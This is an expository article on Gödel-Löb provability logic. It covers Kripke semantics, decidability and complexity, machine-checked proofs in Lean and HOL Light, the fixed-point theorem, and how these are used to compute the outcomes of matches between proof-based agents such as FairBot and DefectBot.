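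Whether GLS proves a formula can always be settled by asking what GL proves. GLS proves a formula A exactly when GL proves that the formulas □B → B, one for each subformula □B of A, together imply A. In the DefectBot example, A is ¬□⊥, whose only boxed subformula is □⊥, so the question is whether GL proves (□⊥ → ⊥) → ¬□⊥. It does, because this formula is a tautology. GLS therefore proves that FairBot defects.

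In a match between programs, GL describes what an opponent can prove if it searches for proofs in PA, and GLS describes what the programs do. Every theorem of GL is also a theorem of GLS, so if PA proves that an agent takes an action, the agent does take it.

### A machine-checked version

Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked this link between GL and arithmetic in Lean 4. They give complete proofs of both incompleteness theorems, both forms of Löb's theorem, both of Solovay's completeness theorems, the fixed-point theorem for GL, and the reduction of GLS to GL. They know of no earlier mechanization that proves Solovay's theorem, or that proves the incompleteness theorems entirely within arithmetic. Russell O'Connor's earlier mechanization assumed several facts needed for the second incompleteness theorem, and Lawrence Paulson's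 used finite sets instead of numbers.

Saitou and Noguchi first treat provability abstractly, as any predicate that satisfies D1, D2 and D3. These conditions and an abstract version of the diagonal lemma are enough to derive Löb's theorem by manipulating symbols. They then construct the actual provability formula and check that it meets the conditions.

That second step normally requires long formal proofs inside arithmetic, which are themselves objects inside Lean. Saitou and Noguchi avoid most of this by reasoning about an arbitrary model of IΣ₁, a fragment of PA with restricted induction. The completeness theorem for first-order logic guarantees that anything true in every model of IΣ₁ is provable in IΣ₁. For Solovay's theorem, they prove that if GL does not prove a formula, the formula fails at the top of some finite tree. They then embed that tree in arithmetic.

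The main proofs, from 2024 and 2025, contained no AI-generated code, though AI helped with some later proofs in modal logic. A few related results still have gaps, including the uniform completeness theorem, which states that there is a single realization under which, for every formula A, PA proves A* exactly when GL proves A. Saitou and Noguchi also keep □A → □□A as an axiom because they consider its derivation "a tedious puzzle".

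### When "provable" is written differently

GL describes the standard provability formula. Some other formulas are true of the same sentences but obey different laws. Barkley Rosser introduced the best-known example in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Let R(φ) be the sentence "some number codes a proof of φ, and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ". Since PA is consistent, R(φ) is true exactly when □φ is. R also satisfies the definition of a provability predicate in *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022), which requires PA to prove R(φ) exactly when it proves φ.

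Yet PA proves ¬R(⊥), a sentence that seems to express PA's own consistency. PA has a proof of ¬⊥, with some code r, and it also proves, case by case, that no number up to r codes a proof of ⊥. Any proof of ⊥ would therefore have a code larger than r, so R(⊥) would still be false.

This does not contradict Gödel's second theorem, because R lacks some of the properties the theorem requires. If R satisfied both D2 and D3, the proof of Löb's theorem would work for R. PA proves R(⊥) → ⊥, so it would then prove ⊥. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) concludes that no Rosser predicate satisfies both conditions.

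Which condition fails depends on details such as the order in which the proofs are numbered. According to *Visibility Theory* (2026), some Rosser predicates satisfy D2 and others satisfy D3. For some of those that satisfy D2, the matching logic is KD, which has K and ¬□⊥ as axioms but lacks Löb's axiom. *The provability logic of all provability predicates* (2022) identifies a different logic, NR4, for those that satisfy D3.

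This difference would matter for a slightly modified FairBot. Suppose an agent goes through PA's proofs in order and stops at the first one that settles its opponent's action. It cooperates if that proof shows cooperation, and otherwise it defects. Let p be the sentence "this agent cooperates with its copy". PA proves p ↔ R(p), but Löb's theorem does not hold for R, so we cannot use the theorem to show that the copies cooperate. The earlier argument against mutual defection also fails. If PA refuted p, it would also prove ¬R(p), but that would not imply that it proves ¬□⊥. The general laws that R obeys do not determine the outcome of this match.

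## Deciding a formula by checking finite chains of worlds

A derivation shows that GL proves a formula, but failing to find one doesn't show that GL can't prove it, because the search may have stopped too early. We can settle both questions with finite structures of worlds, like the trees in Solovay's proof, because GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such structure. For closed formulas, which contain no variables, we need only a single chain of worlds and can read the answer from a short row of truth values.

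### Frames and truth at a world

A Kripke frame, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke, is a nonempty set of worlds with a relation that specifies which worlds each world "sees". A frame becomes a model once we choose which variables are true at each world. The truth of every other formula follows:

- ⊥ is false at every world.
- The connectives follow their usual truth tables at each world separately.
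- □A is true at a world if A is true at every world it sees.

If a world sees no worlds, □A is true there for every A, even ⊥, because it sees no world where A is false.

The frames for GL are finite and transitive (if w sees v and v sees u, then w sees u), and no world in them sees itself. A path that goes from each world to one it sees can therefore never return to an earlier world, since by transitivity that world would see itself. Because the frame is finite, every such path must end, so we can picture the worlds that w sees as lying below w.

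The smallest example has one world, from which no world is accessible, so □p is true there even if p is false. If p is false, then □p → p is false too. This model shows that GL does not prove □p → p, provided that everything GL proves is true in all these models.

### Why Löb's axiom holds

The only difficult part of that proviso is Löb's axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Suppose □φ is false at a world w. We need to show that □(□φ → φ) is false at w too.

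Since □φ is false at w, φ is false at some world below w. If φ is also false at a world below that one, we move there, and continue in this way. The path must end, so it reaches a world v where φ is false but below which φ is true everywhere. By transitivity, v is below w. Since □φ is true at v and φ is false there, □φ → φ is false at v, so □(□φ → φ) is false at w.

GL's other axioms, the tautologies and K, are true at every world of every Kripke model. If formulas are true at every world of a model, so is any formula derived from them by modus ponens or necessitation.

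The argument for Löb's axiom uses all three conditions on frames, and the axiom can fail if we drop any of them. Let p be false at every world of these frames:

- A single world sees itself. Then □p is false, so □p → p is true, and so is □(□p → p).
- The worlds form an endless sequence in which each one sees all the later ones. Again □p is false everywhere, so □(□p → p) is true everywhere.
- World a sees only b, and b sees only c, so the frame is not transitive. At b, □p is false and □p → p is true. At a, □(□p → p) is therefore true, but □p is false.

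Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi state in *A Modular Framework for Proof-Search via Formalised Modal Completeness in HOL Light* that Löb's axiom is true at every world of a frame, whatever values the variables have, exactly when the frame is transitive and has no infinite path. In a finite transitive frame, having no infinite path means that no world is accessible from itself.

Rules of inference can replace these conditions on frames. *Provability Models* (Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda, 2025) attaches a separate theory to each world and counts □A as true at a world when the theory at every world accessible from it proves A. The frame then doesn't have to be transitive if each theory is closed under necessitation, and it can contain infinite paths if each theory is closed under Löb's rule, which infers A from □A → A.

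### Completeness and a first algorithm

The converse also holds: if a formula A is true at every world of every finite, transitive model in which no world sees itself, then GL proves A. The proof starts from a formula A that GL does not prove and builds a model where it fails. Bilotta (2025), in *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems*, follows a version by the logician George Boolos, in which each world is a list of formulas. For every subformula B of A, the list contains either B or ¬B, and GL does not refute the list as a whole. World w sees world v if two things hold:

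1. Whenever □B is in w, both B and □B are in v.
2. Some □E is in v although ¬□E is in w.

The first condition makes the frame transitive, and the second ensures that no world is accessible from itself. The aim is to make each subformula true at exactly the worlds whose lists contain it. Since GL does not prove A, some world's list contains ¬A, and A is false at that world.

The step for boxed formulas uses Löb's axiom. Suppose ¬□B is in w. Then w must see a world v where B fails. For v, we look for a list that contains ¬B and □B, along with C and □C for every □C in w. If GL refuted these formulas together, it would prove that the formulas C and □C imply □B → B. By necessitation and K, the formulas □C in w would then imply □(□B → B), and by Löb's axiom they would imply □B. But w contains ¬□B, so GL would refute w, which contradicts the choice of w.

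In *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic*, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2021) checked the completeness theorem in HOL Light, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only after verifying every step.

A formula with n subformulas has at most 2ⁿ lists of this kind, so if GL does not prove it, it fails in a model with at most 2ⁿ worlds. An algorithm can check the formula in every model up to that size, and GL proves the formula if and only if it holds in all of them. GL is therefore decidable. Church finds this surprising because no algorithm can decide which sentences PA proves.

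### What the decision costs

For a formula with 20 subformulas, the bound is more than a million worlds. An algorithm can save memory by examining a possible countermodel one branch at a time and erasing each branch before starting the next. Each step down a branch makes at least one new boxed subformula true, by condition 2, and those already true stay true, by condition 1, so a branch has no more steps than the formula has boxed subformulas. The memory needed therefore grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, although the time may grow exponentially.

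GL is PSPACE-complete, which means that it belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. Pakhomov (2013) writes in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* that Richard Ladner proved PSPACE-completeness for several other modal logics in 1977, and that the result for GL is easy to obtain, though Ladner's paper does not mention it. Bou and Joosten (2011), in *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard*, cite Chagrov and Zakharyaschev's textbook *Modal Logic* for the theorem.

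*The decision problem of provability logic with only one atom* (Švejdar, 2003) proves that GL remains PSPACE-complete even when formulas are limited to one variable. Chagrov and Rybakov prove the same in the fourth volume of *Advances in Modal Logic*, and also show that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide closed formulas.

Some modal logics stay hard even without variables. Rybakov and Shcherbakov (2025), in *Logics with the axiom of convergence*, list K4 among the logics that are PSPACE-complete even for closed formulas. K4 is GL with the weaker axiom □A → □□A in place of Löb's axiom, so Löb's axiom makes the closed formulas of GL easy. Adding operators to GL can make them hard again, as Bou and Joosten show for a logic that also describes when one theory can interpret another. Pakhomov studies a logic with infinitely many provability operators of increasing strength. Deciding its closed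 formulas is PSPACE-complete, but becomes easy if we allow only a fixed finite number of the operators.

The worst case may matter little in work on agents. *A primer on provability logic* suggests that the formulas in that work are mostly short, and reports that a program for computing matches between agents was fast enough to verify the examples in *Robust Cooperation*.

### One chain for all closed formulas

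In the chain of worlds 0, 1, 2, ..., each world sees all the lower-numbered ones. World 0 sees nothing, for example, and world 2 sees worlds 0 and 1. Any closed formula that GL does not prove fails somewhere on this chain, so we don't need to check any other frame.

To see why, take any world w in a finite GL frame, and let its height n be the number of steps in the longest path from it. The other worlds on that path have heights n − 1, n − 2, ..., 0, and w sees them all by transitivity. It sees no world of height n or more, because that would give a longer path. So w sees worlds of exactly the heights 0 to n − 1, just as world n of the chain does. A closed formula has no variables to distinguish worlds of the same height, so it has the same value at w as at world n. For closed formulas with several operators, Pakhomov uses a more complicated universal model, which reduces to this chain when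 there is only one operator.

We can now calculate truth values row by row. ⊥ is false everywhere. □A is true at a world when A is true at every lower world, so the row for □A has T up to and including the first world where A is false, and F after it. If A is never false, □A is true everywhere.

If we apply this rule repeatedly to ⊥, we find that □⊥ is true only at world 0, □□⊥ only at worlds 0 and 1, and □□□⊥ only at worlds 0, 1 and 2. In general, □ⁿ⊥ is true exactly at the worlds below n. If □ⁿ⊥ is true at worlds 0 to n − 1, it first fails at world n, so □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true at worlds 0 to n.

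The chain is infinite, but the values in a row eventually stop changing. Let d be the formula's nesting depth, the largest number of boxes inside one another. The formula then has the same value at world d and at every world above it:

- ⊥ has depth 0 and the same value everywhere.
- If two formulas have settled by world d, so has any combination of them with ordinary connectives.
- If A has settled by world d and is ever false, it is false at some world no higher than d. By the rule for boxes, □A is false from world d + 1 on. If A is never false, □A is always true.

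So we need to calculate just d + 1 values for each subformula, which takes polynomial time. The rule for boxes also shows that every boxed closed formula is equivalent either to ⊤ or to □ⁿ⊥ for some n. GL therefore proves every closed formula equivalent to a Boolean combination of formulas □ⁿ⊥, a normal form that Bou and Joosten attribute to Boolos.

### Reading the chain as arithmetic

For a closed formula φ, the row of truth values answers three questions about the corresponding sentence of arithmetic:

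- PA proves φ exactly when φ is true at every world.
- PA+n proves φ exactly when φ is true at world n and every world above it.
- φ is actually true exactly when its final value is true, given that PA is sound.

The first rule combines the completeness of the chain with the earlier fact that GL and PA prove the same closed formulas.

The second follows from the first. PA+n is PA with the added axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, so it proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ. The formula ¬□ⁿ⊥ is false below world n, which makes the implication true there, and it is true from world n on. So the implication is true at every world exactly when φ is true from world n on.

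For the third rule, suppose φ is true from world d on. Then PA+d proves φ. If PA is sound, the axiom ¬□ᵈ⊥ is true, so everything PA+d proves is true, including φ. If φ is false from world d on, the same argument shows that ¬φ is true.

A formula's value at a low world can differ from its actual truth value. At world 0, □φ is true for every φ, so even ⊥ counts as provable. World 0 therefore represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so a formula that is false at world 0 is not a theorem of PA, even if it is true.

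World 1 is the only world where ¬□⊥ and □□⊥ are both true, so there PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. In general, at world n the axioms of PA+n are true, but PA+n is inconsistent. Each new consistency axiom excludes one more world. Every PA+n is in fact consistent, so no world on the chain is fully accurate, but each closed formula has its real truth value at all sufficiently high worlds.

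### A worked table

The table applies these rules to three formulas. The rows for □⊥ and □¬□⊥ are intermediate steps.

| Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | T | F | F | F |
| ¬□⊥ | F | T | T | T |
| □□⊥ | T | T | F | F |
| □¬□⊥ | T | F | F | F |
| □¬□⊥ → □⊥ | T | T | T | T |

The formula ¬□⊥ is false at world 0 and true at every world from 1 on, so it is a true sentence that PA+1 proves and PA does not. It is equivalent to "FairBot defects against DefectBot", so the row gives the earlier result about that match without a derivation.

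The formula □□⊥ means that PA proves its own inconsistency. Its final value is F, so it is false. PA does not refute it, because it is true at worlds 0 and 1. PA+1 does not refute it either, because it is true at world 1. PA+2 does refute it, because it is false from world 2 on.

The formula □¬□⊥ → □⊥, which formalizes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, is true at every world, so PA proves it. The formulas □¬□⊥ and □⊥ also have identical rows, so PA proves them equivalent.

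A formula can also change its value more than once. For example, □□⊥ → □⊥ is true at world 0, false at world 1, and true from world 2 on. Neither PA nor PA+1 proves it, even though it is true at world 0. PA+2 is the weakest of these systems that does, because we have to start above the last world where the formula fails.

### A prover for formulas with variables

Once a formula contains variables, the chain is no longer enough. For example, the following formula is true at every world of every chain, whatever values p and q have:

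□((p ∧ □p) → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p)

The formula □((p ∧ □p) → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p) is true at every world of a finite chain. If it failed at some world, that world would see one world where p and □p are true and q is false, and another where q and □q are true and p is false. On a chain, the higher of these two worlds sees the lower, so the box at the higher one contradicts the values at the lower one. GL does not prove the formula, because it can fail when the worlds branch. In a model with three worlds, let the top world see the other two, which don't see each other, and let p be true only at the first of these and q only at the second. Both halves of the formula then fail at the top world.

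For such formulas we can use the HOL Light Library for Modal Systems (HOLMS). Bilotta describes a 2025 version that covers GL and three other logics, and a later version by Bilotta and colleagues covers seven.

Bilotta also describes a simpler procedure that often failed. It used the completeness theorem to replace "GL proves A" with "A is true at every world of every suitable finite frame", expanded the definitions, and passed the result to HOL Light's general-purpose first-order prover. This worked for some formulas that hold in every Kripke frame. But the prover stopped with the message "Too deep" on □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, which is the last formula in the table with ¬□⊥ written as □⊥ → ⊥.

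Bilotta's explanation is that the general prover has a limit on its search, and the search space can be too large even for a decidable logic. The procedure did not use the bound of 2ⁿ worlds, and adding it would have been one way to improve the method. Another likely obstacle is that this formula fails in some infinite transitive frames in which no world sees itself. Any proof must therefore use the fact that the frame is finite, which first-order logic cannot express.

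The working prover operates directly on statements of the form "A is true at world x" and "x sees y". It works backward from the formula to be proved, and it has a special rule for boxes in GL. To prove that □B is true at x, it introduces a new world y below x, assumes that □B is true at y, and tries to prove that B is true at y. The extra assumption is legitimate for the same reason that Löb's axiom holds. If B fails anywhere below x, we can take y to be a lowest world where it fails, so □B is true at y.

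The simpler procedure could not prove □¬□⊥ → □⊥, but this one can in a few steps. We assume that □¬□⊥ is true at w. To prove that □⊥ is true at w, we introduce a world y below w and assume that □⊥ is true at y. But □¬□⊥ at w implies that ¬□⊥ is true at y, and this contradiction completes the proof.

For GL this search always ends. If it succeeds, HOL Light returns a theorem that GL proves the formula. If it gets stuck, the worlds it has introduced describe a possible countermodel, and in the later version HOL Light checks that the formula fails there. Bilotta reports that the 2025 version usually took seconds on a mid-range laptop, and at most a few minutes. Bilotta and colleagues report that proof search for GL is substantially faster than in the original prover on which HOLMS builds. One of their examples is □¬□a → □b, an instance of □¬□A → □B, which took four lines to derive by hand.

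## Solving self-referential equations with the fixed-point theorem

The chain of worlds is enough to decide any closed formula, but the sentences that describe agents usually refer to themselves. FairBot's match against its copy gives the equation p ↔ □p, with the unknown sentence p on both sides. The diagonal lemma guarantees that some sentence satisfies the equation, but not that the sentence is true or provable. The fixed-point theorem of provability logic lets us solve such equations for p. The solution doesn't contain p, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Provability Logic* summarizes the theorem as showing that "self-reference is not really necessary".

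### Existence and uniqueness

The theorem applies to a formula A(p) that is modalized in p, which means that every p in it lies inside a box. For example, ¬□p and □(p → q) are modalized in p, but p ∧ □p is not.

A(p) has a fixed point, which is a formula H such that GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H). The formula H does not contain p, and all of its variables appear in A(p). An algorithm computes H from A(p).

Uniqueness: if GL also proves H′ ↔ A(H′), then GL ⊢ H ↔ H′.

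We call H a fixed point of A(p). Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in the mid-1970s that such an H exists. Sambin's proof works purely by manipulating formulas, so it gives a procedure for finding H, as Kurahashi and Okawa (2018) note in *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability*. Uniqueness is usually credited to Claudio Bernardi, though according to *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (2017), Sambin and de Jongh also discovered it independently.

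In Amsterdam, the proof that fixed points are unique came before the proof that they are definable. Smorynski (2012), in *speaking of provability logic*, recalls hearing from de Jongh that he and Löb had proved uniqueness. Smorynski suggested that an explicit formula must then follow from Beth's theorem, which says roughly that anything a theory determines uniquely can also be defined explicitly. De Jongh replied that nobody had proved Beth's theorem for provability logic, and Smorynski soon proved that the fixed points are definable.

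### Why the unknown must be inside a box

Without the condition on boxes, both parts of the theorem can fail. Every sentence satisfies p ↔ p, and no sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬p.

A box prevents the value of p at a world from depending on itself, because □B(p) at that world depends only on lower worlds. So if A(p) is modalized in p, the values of p at lower worlds determine A(p) at that world, and the equation p ↔ A(p) determines p there.

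This also proves uniqueness. Let p and r both satisfy the equation at a world w and at every world below it, and suppose they differ at w. Among w and the worlds below it, choose a lowest world v where they differ. They agree everywhere below v, so A(p) and A(r) have the same value at v. But p and r equal A(p) and A(r) there, so they agree at v, which is a contradiction. By the completeness of GL, it follows that GL proves

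(p ↔ A(p)) ∧ □(p ↔ A(p)) ∧ (r ↔ A(r)) ∧ □(r ↔ A(r)) → (p ↔ r)

Barasz and colleagues use this formula to extend uniqueness to arbitrary sentences of arithmetic, including those that no modal formula expresses. Suppose PA proves φ ↔ A(φ) and φ′ ↔ A(φ′). By D1, PA also proves that it proves these equivalences. The formula's four assumptions are then all theorems of PA, so by the soundness of GL, PA proves φ ↔ φ′. For example, any two sentences that PA proves equivalent to their own unprovability are equivalent to each other, even if we construct them differently.

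The condition is sufficient but not necessary. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) reports Visser's result that a fixed point still exists if every p outside a box is positive, which means roughly that it lies under an even number of negations. This weaker condition allows p ↔ p, so it doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Some equations of this kind still have only one. For example, if PA proves p ↔ (p ∨ □p), then it proves □p → p, and by Löb's theorem it proves p. The only solution is therefore ⊤.

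### Solving an equation with one box

If the whole right side is a boxed formula □D(p), the solution is □D(⊤). In other words, we replace p inside the box with ⊤. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2026), in *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics*, derive this for logics that describe two proof systems at once. For GL, let H be □D(⊤). The derivation is:

1. H → □H, because H begins with a box.
2. H → (D(H) ↔ D(⊤)) and H → (□D(H) ↔ □D(⊤)), because H is interchangeable with ⊤ when H and □H are both true.
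3. H → □D(H), from line 2, since □D(⊤) is H.
4. D(H) → (H → D(⊤)), also from line 2.
5. □D(H) → □(H → D(⊤)), by necessitation and K.
6. □D(H) → H, by Löb's axiom, since H is □D(⊤).

Lines 3 and 6 together give H ↔ □D(H).

More generally, the box may be only part of the right side. We can then write the equation as p ↔ B(□D(p)), where B(x) is a formula that doesn't contain p. The solution is B(□D(B(⊤))). To get it, we replace the boxed part with ⊤, which gives B(⊤), and then substitute B(⊤) for p in the original right side.

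| Equation | B(x) | D(p) | B(⊤) | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | x | p | ⊤ | □⊤, equivalent to ⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬x | p | ⊥ | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □¬p | x | ¬p | ⊤ | □¬⊤, equivalent to □⊥ |
| p ↔ (□p → q) | x → q | p | q | □q → q |

The first row matches Löb's answer to Henkin. The second shows that Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA. The third shows that a sentence equivalent to its own refutability is equivalent to the inconsistency of PA. Such a sentence is therefore false, but PA does not refute it.

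The last equation defines the sentence ψ in the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem, with q in place of φ. So ψ is equivalent to □φ → φ, the sentence that the theorem assumes PA can prove.

### Several boxed parts

Suppose the right side of the equation is B(□D₁(p), ..., □Dₖ(p)), and the k boxed parts contain every occurrence of p. For each i, replace the boxed part □Dᵢ(p) with ⊤. This leaves an equation with k − 1 boxed parts, which we solve in the same way to get Hᵢ. The solution of the original equation is then

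H = B(□D₁(H₁), ..., □Dₖ(Hₖ))

The process ends because an equation with no boxed parts left has no p on its right side.

For example, the sentence "if PA proves this sentence, then PA also refutes it" gives the equation p ↔ (□p → □¬p). Replacing □p with ⊤ leaves p ↔ □¬p, whose solution is □⊥. Replacing □¬p with ⊤ leaves p ↔ ⊤, whose solution is ⊤. We then substitute □⊥ for p in □p and ⊤ for p in □¬p, which gives □□⊥ → □¬⊤. This is equivalent to □□⊥ → □⊥, the earlier example of a true sentence that PA+1 cannot prove.

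Van Benthem (2024), in *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic*, explains why the method works, following a proof that Lisa Reidhaar-Olson published in 1990. In any finite model for GL, we can fill in the values of p from the lowest worlds upward, since the equation determines each value from those below it. Let P stand for the resulting pattern of values. It is enough to show that □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) and □Dᵢ(P) have the same value at every world:

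- Suppose □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is true at w. It is then true at every world below w too, so replacing it with ⊤ makes no difference at any of these worlds. Hᵢ therefore satisfies the original equation there, and by uniqueness it agrees with P. So □Dᵢ(P) is true at w.
- Suppose □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is false at w. Among w and the worlds below it, choose a lowest world v where it is false. By the first case, Hᵢ agrees with P below v, so □Dᵢ(P) is also false at v. A boxed formula that is false at v is false at every world above v, so □Dᵢ(P) is false at w.

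H therefore has the same values as P in every finite model, so it satisfies the equation. By completeness, GL proves H ↔ A(H).

### Several equations at once

Two programs that reason about each other give two equations, each of which may contain both unknowns. We can solve such a system by substitution, as in algebra: we solve the first equation for its unknown while treating the other unknowns as ordinary variables, substitute the solution into the remaining equations, and repeat. *On the Provability Logic of HA* (2022) uses the same argument, an induction on the number of equations, to show that such systems can also be solved in an intuitionistic version of GL, which lacks the law that every sentence is true or false.

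For example, let p state that PA does not prove q, and let q state that PA proves p:

p ↔ ¬□q
q ↔ □p

Substituting the first equation into the second gives q ↔ □¬□q. The right side is a boxed formula, so we replace the q inside with ⊤ and get □¬□⊤, which is equivalent to □⊥. Putting this back into the first equation gives p ↔ ¬□□⊥. So p, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, is true, and q is false.

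A system has a unique solution if every unknown is inside a box wherever it appears on a right side. Sierra Miranda and Studer use a weaker condition, which requires boxes only around the first unknown in the first equation, the first two in the second, and so on. This allows systems such as p ↔ ¬q together with q ↔ □p. The unboxed q causes no problem because substituting ¬q for p in the second equation gives q ↔ □¬q, where q is inside a box.

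### Solving closed systems world by world

The substitution method above can be slow. With k boxed parts, it may need a separate equation for each subset of parts that we could replace with ⊤, for a total of up to 2ᵏ equations. Ten parts could require 1,024.

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes a faster method for equations that contain no variables except the unknowns. We calculate everything at world 0, where every boxed formula is true, then at world 1, and so on up the chain. At each world, the lower worlds determine the boxed formulas, and the equations then give the unknowns. For the two equations above, the calculation is:

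| Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □p | T | F | F | F |
| □q | T | T | F | F |
| p, which equals ¬□q | F | F | T | T |
| q, which equals □p | T | F | F | F |

The row for p is the same as the row for ¬□□⊥, and the row for q is the same as the row for □⊥, so the two methods agree.

Even if we don't recognize a row, we can turn it into a formula, because world n is the only world where □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true. If the unknown is true at only finitely many worlds, we join the formulas for those worlds with "or". Otherwise, we do this for the worlds where it is false and negate the result. These formulas satisfy the equations at every world of the chain, so GL proves they are solutions.

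This works only if the values eventually stop changing. To prove that they do, suppose the equations contain m different boxed subformulas. All of them are true at world 0, and by the rule for boxes each changes at most once, from true to false.

Suppose that no boxed subformula changes between worlds n and n + 1. The boxed subformulas determine the unknowns, and the two together determine all the other subformulas, so every subformula has the same value at both worlds. For some □C to change from true to false at world n + 2, C would have to be true at world n and false at world n + 1, but it has the same value at both. So nothing changes at world n + 2 either, and by the same argument nothing ever changes again.

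The changes must therefore come at consecutive worlds, starting at world 1, and there can be at most m of them. All values have settled by world m, so we need to calculate values at no more than m + 1 worlds. In the example, m is 2, and the last change comes at world 2.

This proof depends on the fact that a boxed formula never becomes true again after it has been false. Van Benthem describes an example by de Jongh that replaces the box with an operator for "in most of the worlds below". Consider the equation "p is true at a world exactly when p is false at most of the worlds below it". We can still calculate p from the bottom up:

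- At world 0, p is false, since there are no worlds below it.
- At world 1, p is true, since it is false at the only world below.
- At world 2, p is false, since it is false at only one of the two worlds below.
- At world 3, p is true, since it is false at two of the three worlds below.

The value of p keeps alternating forever, with p true at exactly the odd-numbered worlds. This is the equation's only solution on the chain, but no formula of that language defines it.

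### What uniqueness means for agents

Suppose we defined agents by what their opponents actually do, instead of by what PA can prove. Two agents that each copy the other's action would satisfy p ↔ q and q ↔ p, which allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If one copied its opponent and the other did the opposite, no pair of actions would fit. Barasz and colleagues point out this problem in earlier work by Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge, who looked for consistent combinations of strategies that depend on each other's outputs. There are often several such combinations or none, so the approach doesn't give an algorithm for choosing an action.

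When every action in the equations appears inside a box, the equations allow only one behavior. Let X and Y be two agents described by modal formulas. PA proves that the sentence [X(Y)=C] satisfies the corresponding equations. The closed formula we calculate also satisfies them, so by uniqueness PA proves that the two are equivalent. X therefore cooperates exactly when the closed formula is true, which we can read from its final value on the chain. No other detail of the source code affects whether X cooperates, including how the program refers to itself.

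Uniqueness applies only to solutions that PA can prove to be solutions. Mutual defection between two FairBots does not count as a second solution to p ↔ □p. Substituting ⊥ for p gives ⊥ ↔ □⊥, which is true, but PA does not prove it because the two sides differ at world 0.

### Which assumptions the fixed points need

The construction of fixed points uses Löb's axiom, and the fixed points can in turn be used to derive the axiom. If a logic has K, necessitation and □A → □□A, and for every φ there is a ψ that the logic proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, then the logic also proves Löb's axiom. Onoprienko and Vereshchagin describe this derivation as standard. The proof first derives □ψ → □φ, and necessitation then gives □(□ψ → □φ). If we assume □(□φ → φ), K gives □(□ψ → φ), which is equivalent to □ψ. Since □ψ → □φ, we get □φ.

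Lorenzo Sacchetti studied some logics weaker than GL in which the theorem also holds. According to Kurahashi and Okawa, he proved that the fixed points exist but did not give a way to compute them. These logics cannot contain □A → □□A because, by the argument above, they would then be GL.

Kumasaka and Kurahashi (2026), in *Fixed points in abstract provability structures*, start from much weaker assumptions. An abstract provability structure is a collection of "sentences", ordered by which ones follow from which. It has an operation □ for provability and a separate operation ⊠ for refutability, but no negation or implication. The operations must meet four conditions:

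- If y follows from x, then □y follows from □x, and ⊠x follows from ⊠y.
- ⊥ is refutable.
- If a sentence implies that y is both provable and refutable, it also implies that ⊤ is refutable.
- ⊠x implies □⊠x.

These conditions don't guarantee fixed points. For example, a structure can contain only ⊤ and ⊥, with □ leaving each unchanged and ⊠ swapping them. An equation with an odd number of ⊠'s, such as p = ⊠p, then has no solution, while one with an even number, such as p = ⊠⊠p, has two. Provability is the same as truth in this structure, so these equations are again p ↔ ¬p and p ↔ p.

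Kumasaka and Kurahashi consider equations that set p equal to a string of □'s and ⊠'s applied to p. Assuming that every sentence implies ⊤, they show that if p = ⊠p has a solution, then every such equation with at least one ⊠ has exactly one solution. In GL, p = ⊠p corresponds to p ↔ □¬p, whose solution is a sentence equivalent to its own refutability.

They add conjunction and a condition that plays the role of K, then show that a version of Löb's theorem follows if the equation p = ⊠(p ∧ x) has a solution for every x. They also show that the converse fails, by constructing a structure that satisfies Löb's theorem and the K-like condition but in which no equation of the earlier kind with an odd number of ⊠'s has a solution.

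In this structure too, □ leaves every sentence unchanged. This is possible only because ⊠ is a separate operation. In GL, refuting a sentence means proving its negation, so □ determines ⊠. If □A were equivalent to A for every A, PA would prove every instance of □A → A, which Löb's theorem rules out. Löb's theorem alone therefore doesn't guarantee fixed points, and GL's construction also relies on the connectives that link refutability to provability.

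## Computing what two proof-based agents do to each other

FairBot checks only how its opponent acts toward FairBot. An agent could also check how its opponent acts toward other programs, which would let it distinguish opponents that FairBot treats alike. Each such check adds another match to work out, but the calculation is still finite for a large class of agents.

### Modal agents and their rank

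A modal agent bases its action only on what PA can prove about its opponent's actions, against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler agents. In the definition by Barasz and colleagues, a modal agent X with the list Y₁, ..., Yₙ has a modal formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

[X(Z)=C] ↔ φ([Z(X)=C], [Z(Y₁)=C], ..., [Z(Yₙ)=C])

Every action on the right side must be inside a box.

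An agent with an empty list has rank 0. Any other agent's rank is one more than the highest rank on its list. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot all have rank 0, and their formulas are ⊤, ⊥ and □q, where q stands for "the opponent cooperates with this agent". The ranks prevent an infinite regress in which working out one match always requires working out another. Arbital's *Modal combat* instead uses "rank" for the maximum depth of nested boxes.

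The formula could also mention X's own action against Z, as long as each mention is inside a box. This would not produce any new agents, because we could use the fixed-point theorem to solve for X's action and get a formula that mentions only Z's actions.

### Why only the formulas matter

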